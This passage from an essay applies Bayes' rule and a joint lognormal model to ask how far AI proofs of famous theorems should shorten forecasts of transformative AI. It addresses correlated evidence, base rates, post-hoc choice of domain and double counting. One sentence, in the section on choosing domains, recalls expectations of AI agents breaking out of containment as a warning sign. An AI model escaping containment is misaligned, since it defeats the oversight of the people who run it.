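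Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to update. He argues that METR's report shouldn't have surprised people so much, because AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. If Mowshowitz is right, some of the November revisions were delayed reactions to older evidence, possibly including mathematics. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

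The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months for coding uplift, longer than Anthropic's surveys suggested, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research his essay. Patel then interviewed Christiano, and a day later the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström 2026) that the interview had added to his reasons for shortening his own timeline. Four people who revise their forecasts after reading METR's report and one another's arguments provide much less evidence than four who reach the same conclusion independently. People whose forecasts haven't changed have less reason to publish an update, so public revisions may exaggerate how far opinion has moved.

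Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by saying in advance how much a result would change their forecasts. In his bet with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Olympiad gold by 2025 might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to 40%, or about 3% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. His November forecast of one in three within a single year is about ten times as high. The two forecasts are for different events, and the second assumes that nobody slows development, but the Olympiad result can still explain only a small part of the change. Christiano did not say in advance how much the theorems that followed would change his forecast.

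## How large a revision the evidence can justify

Anyone who shortens a timeline because AI proved famous theorems is implicitly claiming that those proofs were more likely if transformative AI is near than if it is far off. Bayes' rule lets a reader calculate how much more likely from the old and new forecasts, and judge whether that is plausible.

### What a given revision requires

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving within five years, which is odds of 3 to 7. A forecast of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and a forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. The likelihood ratios needed to get there are

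1 / (3/7) ≈ 2.3 and (7/3) / (3/7) ≈ 5.4.

A ratio of 5.4 is a strong claim. It implies that the proofs had at most an 18% chance of appearing by now if transformative AI is more than five years away, even if they were certain to appear if it is closer. For a ratio of 2.3, the limit is 43%. A forecaster who thinks AI would probably have proved these theorems even if transformative AI is further off, because developers can train it on checkable problems, is above both limits and can't consistently raise their forecast even to 50%.

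The revised forecast depends as much on the starting probability as on the likelihood ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the AI experts gave 9%. A likelihood ratio of 5.4 would raise the superforecasters' figure to about 5% and the experts' to about 35%.

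Many forecasters give some weight to both the general-improvement hypothesis and the checkability hypothesis. They can't simply average the two likelihood ratios. Suppose each hypothesis has a 50% chance of being right, and the chances of the proofs appearing by now are as follows:

| | Transformative AI is near | It is further off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | 40% | 10% | 4 |
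| Checkability | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Average chance | 35% | 20% | 1.75 |

The correct likelihood ratio is 1.75, not the 2.5 you get by averaging 4 and 1, because under the checkability hypothesis the proofs were fairly likely even if transformative AI is far away. This ratio raises the 30% forecast to 43%.

### A joint model of two dates

These calculations use only the fact that AI proved the theorems, but how early it did so also matters. A simple model can account for this. Let M and A be the number of years from the date of the forecast to a mathematical milestone and to transformative AI, respectively. Assume the logarithms of M and A are jointly normal, with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r. Logarithms are convenient because waiting times can't be negative and being wrong by a factor of two is about as bad for a short wait as for a long one.

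Suppose both medians are 20 years. The model then says

ln(A/20) = r × ln(M/20) + σ × √(1 − r²) × z,

where z is a standard normal variable independent of M. If the milestone comes after three years, M is 3. The median of z is zero, so the last term drops out when we take the median of A:

median of A = 20 × (3/20)^r.

This gives 20 years if r is 0, about 11 if r is 0.3 and about 4 if r is 0.8. If r is 1, transformative AI should arrive together with the theorem.

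The milestone may have come early because AI in general advanced faster than expected, or because this milestone was easier than it looked. Only the general advance affects the date of transformative AI. In this model, the correlation r is the share of the variance in each date (on the logarithmic scale) that comes from causes common to both. If r is 0.3, a forecaster should attribute 30% of the surprise to AI in general and the rest to mathematics.

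The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended the same kind of correction for ordinary forecasts. In an example from *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a publisher's expert expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. If the correlation between such predictions and actual sales is 0.6, the forecast should be 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. People tend to skip this step and make the forecast as extreme as their impression. Kahneman and Tversky found that experts make this error too, though they hadn't systematically tested whether their procedure corrects it.

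Uncertainty shrinks much less than the median moves. The standard deviation is multiplied by √(1 − r²), which is 0.95 when r is 0.3. With σ initially at 0.8, the theorem shifts the middle half of the forecast from about 12–34 years to about 7–19 years.

**Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet.** The formula for the median doesn't account for the first three years passing without transformative AI. Let q be the probability, given the theorem, that it would have arrived in those years. Removing that part of the distribution moves the median to the (1 + q)/2 quantile of the original distribution. The correction depends on σ, which is again 0.8 in this table. The last two columns give forecasts from year 3.

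| r | Median by the formula | Corrected median | Chance within the next five years | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 years | 20.2 years | 12% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11.3 years | 11.8 years | 30% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 years | 8.3 years | 47% | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 years | 5.0 years | 87% | 48 |

The correction matters most when r is high, because transformative AI would then have been more likely to arrive already (a 21% chance when r is 0.8). Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains a model by Tom Davidson that uses similar reasoning without any milestone. The model treats each calendar year as a trial with an unknown, constant chance of producing AGI, so each year without AGI lowers the estimate of that chance. After a long wait, three more years without AGI make little difference. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72 after 70 years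 without it and 1/75 after 73.

In this example, even a correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to a likelihood ratio above 3, because the example assumes a very large surprise. With a median of 20 years and σ at 0.8, the theorem had less than a 1% chance of arriving within three years.

### The missing base rate

To choose r, a forecaster needs to know how often early arrival in one domain has accompanied early arrival in another. The revision depends on this base rate, not on how often transformative AI has followed past breakthroughs.

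Under the model, if a milestone arrives before its median date, the chance that transformative AI also arrives before its own median date is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

That is 50% when r is 0, 60% when r is 0.3 and 80% when r is 0.8. We would need about 100 independent cases to distinguish 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence. We have far fewer, and we don't know the date of transformative AI in any of them. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. The best substitute is to compare forecasting errors about AI's progress in mathematics with forecasting errors about other kinds of AI progress.

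**Forecast errors.** The groups that underestimated AI in mathematics made at least ten other AI forecasts whose outcomes are now reasonably clear. Hypermind's forecasters made three, the tournament's superforecasters two and the expert panel one. The other four cover the areas besides mathematics that Planned Obsolescence scored in August. AI did better than forecast in seven cases, worse in one, and roughly as forecast in two, logistics and video. Counting each of those two as half gives 8 out of 10, or a correlation of about 0.8.

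This figure is only illustrative. The same few language models produced most of the results, so there are far fewer than ten independent cases, and nearly all of them come from tests with checkable answers. Logistics is the closest to messy work, and AI was no further ahead there than the blog had predicted. The blog estimated that progress across its five areas was 30% to 50% faster than expected, but one year of data isn't enough to tell how much of that had a common cause. The same general advance in 2026 affected all five areas, so it counts as only one observation.

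Forecasts for 2025 are of limited help. The AI Digest survey was almost exactly right about FrontierMath, so it can't show what happens in other areas when mathematics advances sooner than expected. But Epoch AI's analysis shows that errors in other areas can go in different directions. Forecasters expected a best score of 62% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, and the actual best was 82%. They were close on open-ended machine-learning problems and overestimated how well AI would do on software bugs. The *AI 2027* team's predictions for the same year were similarly mixed, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was behind the predicted pace. If one cause determined every kind of AI progress, these errors should mostly have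 gone in the same direction.

METR's 2025 comparison found similar doubling times in mathematics, science, programming and computer use, but much slower growth in self-driving. Similar average growth is weak evidence about r, because two domains can both have a doubling time of four months for years without one speeding up when the other does. Changes in growth rates are more informative. Most of Epoch AI's measures accelerated together when reasoning models arrived, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in the same year as the famous proofs. However, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% reliability grew more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

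The evidence therefore suggests that benchmarks correlate highly with one another, and that mathematics has a lower, poorly known correlation with messy work. An illustrative range for the correlation between mathematics and the ability to do most intellectual work is 0.3 to 0.6, since a single number would be falsely precise. Transformative AI also depends on factories, regulation and how fast firms reorganise. If mathematics is connected to economic change only through AI's abilities, r is this correlation multiplied by the correlation between ability and economic change. If the second correlation is 0.6, again only as an illustration, r falls to between 0.18 and 0.36. The median of 20 years in the example would then fall to between 10 and 14 years.

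### Applying the model to the expert panel

The expert panel's forecasts give a more realistic example, though for AGI rather than transformative AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, which imply a σ of about 0.8.

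The panel's forecasts for a Millennium problem date from the summer of 2025. The medians in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al.) roughly match a median wait of 12 years and a σ of 1.2. To combine these forecasts with the panel's AGI forecasts, we have to assume that the panel would have given similar AGI dates in 2025. This is plausible because its views changed slowly. On a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 over those nine months.

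OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came after about 1.2 years, a tenth of the median wait. When the two standard deviations differ, the exponent r has to be multiplied by their ratio, here 0.8/1.2. Counting from mid-2025, the median wait for AGI becomes

24.5 × (1/10)^(0.67r) years.

The median date moves from 2050 to 2041 if r is 0.3, and to 2035 if r is 0.6. Both shifts are large, but the choice of r alone changes the median by six years.

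Individual experts should also revise by different amounts. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the panel gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30%. With the same σ of 1.2, answers of 81% and 30% imply median waits for a solution of about five and 29 years. If r is 0.3, the proof should shorten the more optimistic expert's wait for AGI by about 26% and the more sceptical expert's by about 47%.

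A formula that pulls every forecast towards the average will almost never predict something exceptional, as transformative AI would be. Kahneman and Tversky accept this consequence of the method because an imperfect forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others. That is a good reason to accept the correction for the median forecast, but not to ignore early dates, which still have a substantial probability for any r in the illustrative range.

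### Choosing the domain afterwards

Suppose that observers follow ten independent domains, and that AI has a 10% chance of a surprising success in each. The chance of at least one surprise is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Someone who waits for a surprise and then calls that domain the crucial one will usually find something to be impressed by.

The effect on the likelihood ratio can be large. Suppose that the chance of a surprise in each domain is 20% if transformative AI is near and 10% if it isn't. A success in a domain chosen beforehand has a ratio of 2 and raises a 30% forecast to 46%. The fact that at least one of the ten domains produced a surprise has a ratio of only 0.89/0.65 ≈ 1.4, which raises the forecast to 37%. If the observer also knows that the other nine produced no surprise, the ratio is

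2 × (0.8/0.9)^9 ≈ 0.7,

and the forecast should fall to 23%. A spectacular success in one domain can be part of a record that, taken as a whole, is evidence against transformative AI being near. AI's actual record in 2026 is better than this, since it also did surprisingly well in programming and freelance projects.

There is good evidence that people chose mathematics as a sign of transformative AI before AI succeeded at it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists expected clear warning signs before AI could take over the world, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the Millennium problems. This is a recollection, and people remember warnings that came true better than ones that didn't. But Metaculus opened its question about AI and the Millennium problems in October 2024, almost two years before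 the Navier–Stokes proof, so at least some forecasters had picked these problems in advance.

Aaronson mainly criticises the opposite mistake, in which sceptics respond to each success by saying that nobody ever doubted AI could do that, then name something it hasn't done yet as the real test. With enough domains to choose from, there will nearly always be one where AI still fails. Naming a domain in advance prevents both mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee a high likelihood ratio. Everyone could agree to use a famous theorem as the test, and AI might still prove it long before it could transform the economy.

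Forecasters can also state the likelihood ratio in advance. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would substantially change their views about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average question from the interviews that resolves in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight people's guesses about their own future reactions are weak evidence for the exact factor, but the result suggests that the milestones attracting the most attention may not be the most useful for predicting whether transformative AI will arrive early or late.

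### Counting one cause twice

Between 8 September and 23 November 2026, AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. If the three proofs were independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio of 8 would raise a 30% forecast to 77%.

But the proofs came from two companies' newest models within eleven weeks. Once one of these models could solve a problem of that difficulty, further successes were likely whether or not transformative AI was near. Suppose that after the first proof, each of the other two had a 90% chance if transformative AI was near and an 80% chance if it wasn't. Each would then multiply the odds by only 0.9/0.8 ≈ 1.13. The combined ratio for all three proofs would be about 2.5, which would raise the forecast to 52%, only six percentage points higher than after the first proof alone.

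The same mistake is possible with forecasting methods. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and consider the trend towards earlier AGI dates more convincing because all of them show it. They also warn that AI companies' forecasts and investments reinforce each other. Survey respondents and market participants read about the same models and benchmarks, so their errors probably overlap a lot. If the errors of n equally accurate methods all have a correlation of c with one another, averaging them is only as good as averaging

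n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent methods. For three methods and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.15. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people would trust three experts who all agree more than a panel of twelve in which ten agree. Agreement is persuasive even when it comes from a small amount of shared evidence.

### Evidence that direct measures already include

When AI proves a theorem, the result is useful to forecasters mainly as indirect evidence of what AI can do elsewhere. Forecasters who have already used direct measures of those abilities should give the result much less weight.

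The joint model can include a direct measure of messy work. Suppose that progress in mathematics has a correlation of 0.4 with the date of transformative AI, that progress on messy work has a correlation of 0.7 with it, and that the two kinds of progress have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. These numbers are again only illustrative. On its own, mathematics has a weight of 0.4 in the exponent. Once the forecaster knows both, its weight is

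(0.4 − 0.7 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.07.

In the example with medians of 20 years, an early theorem alone would reduce the median for transformative AI to about nine years. If the forecaster also knew that messy work was progressing exactly as expected, the median would be almost 18 years. If messy work were instead far ahead of schedule, the median would be much lower, but nearly all of that change would come from the direct measure of messy work.

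The AI Futures Project's model already relies on more direct evidence about programming. Lifland and colleagues give coding uplift the most weight, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder. A forecaster who adopted their dates and then moved them earlier because of the Riemann hypothesis would count much of the same progress twice. The same applies to anyone who has already revised a forecast because of METR's assessment of Anthropic or the 41.3% score on the Remote Labor Index.

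Direct measures can also be noisy or out of date, and then evidence from mathematics counts for more. It counts most for work that nobody has measured, such as running a hospital ward for a year. But the correlation with performance in mathematics is also least known for such work and, if the checkability hypothesis is right, lowest.
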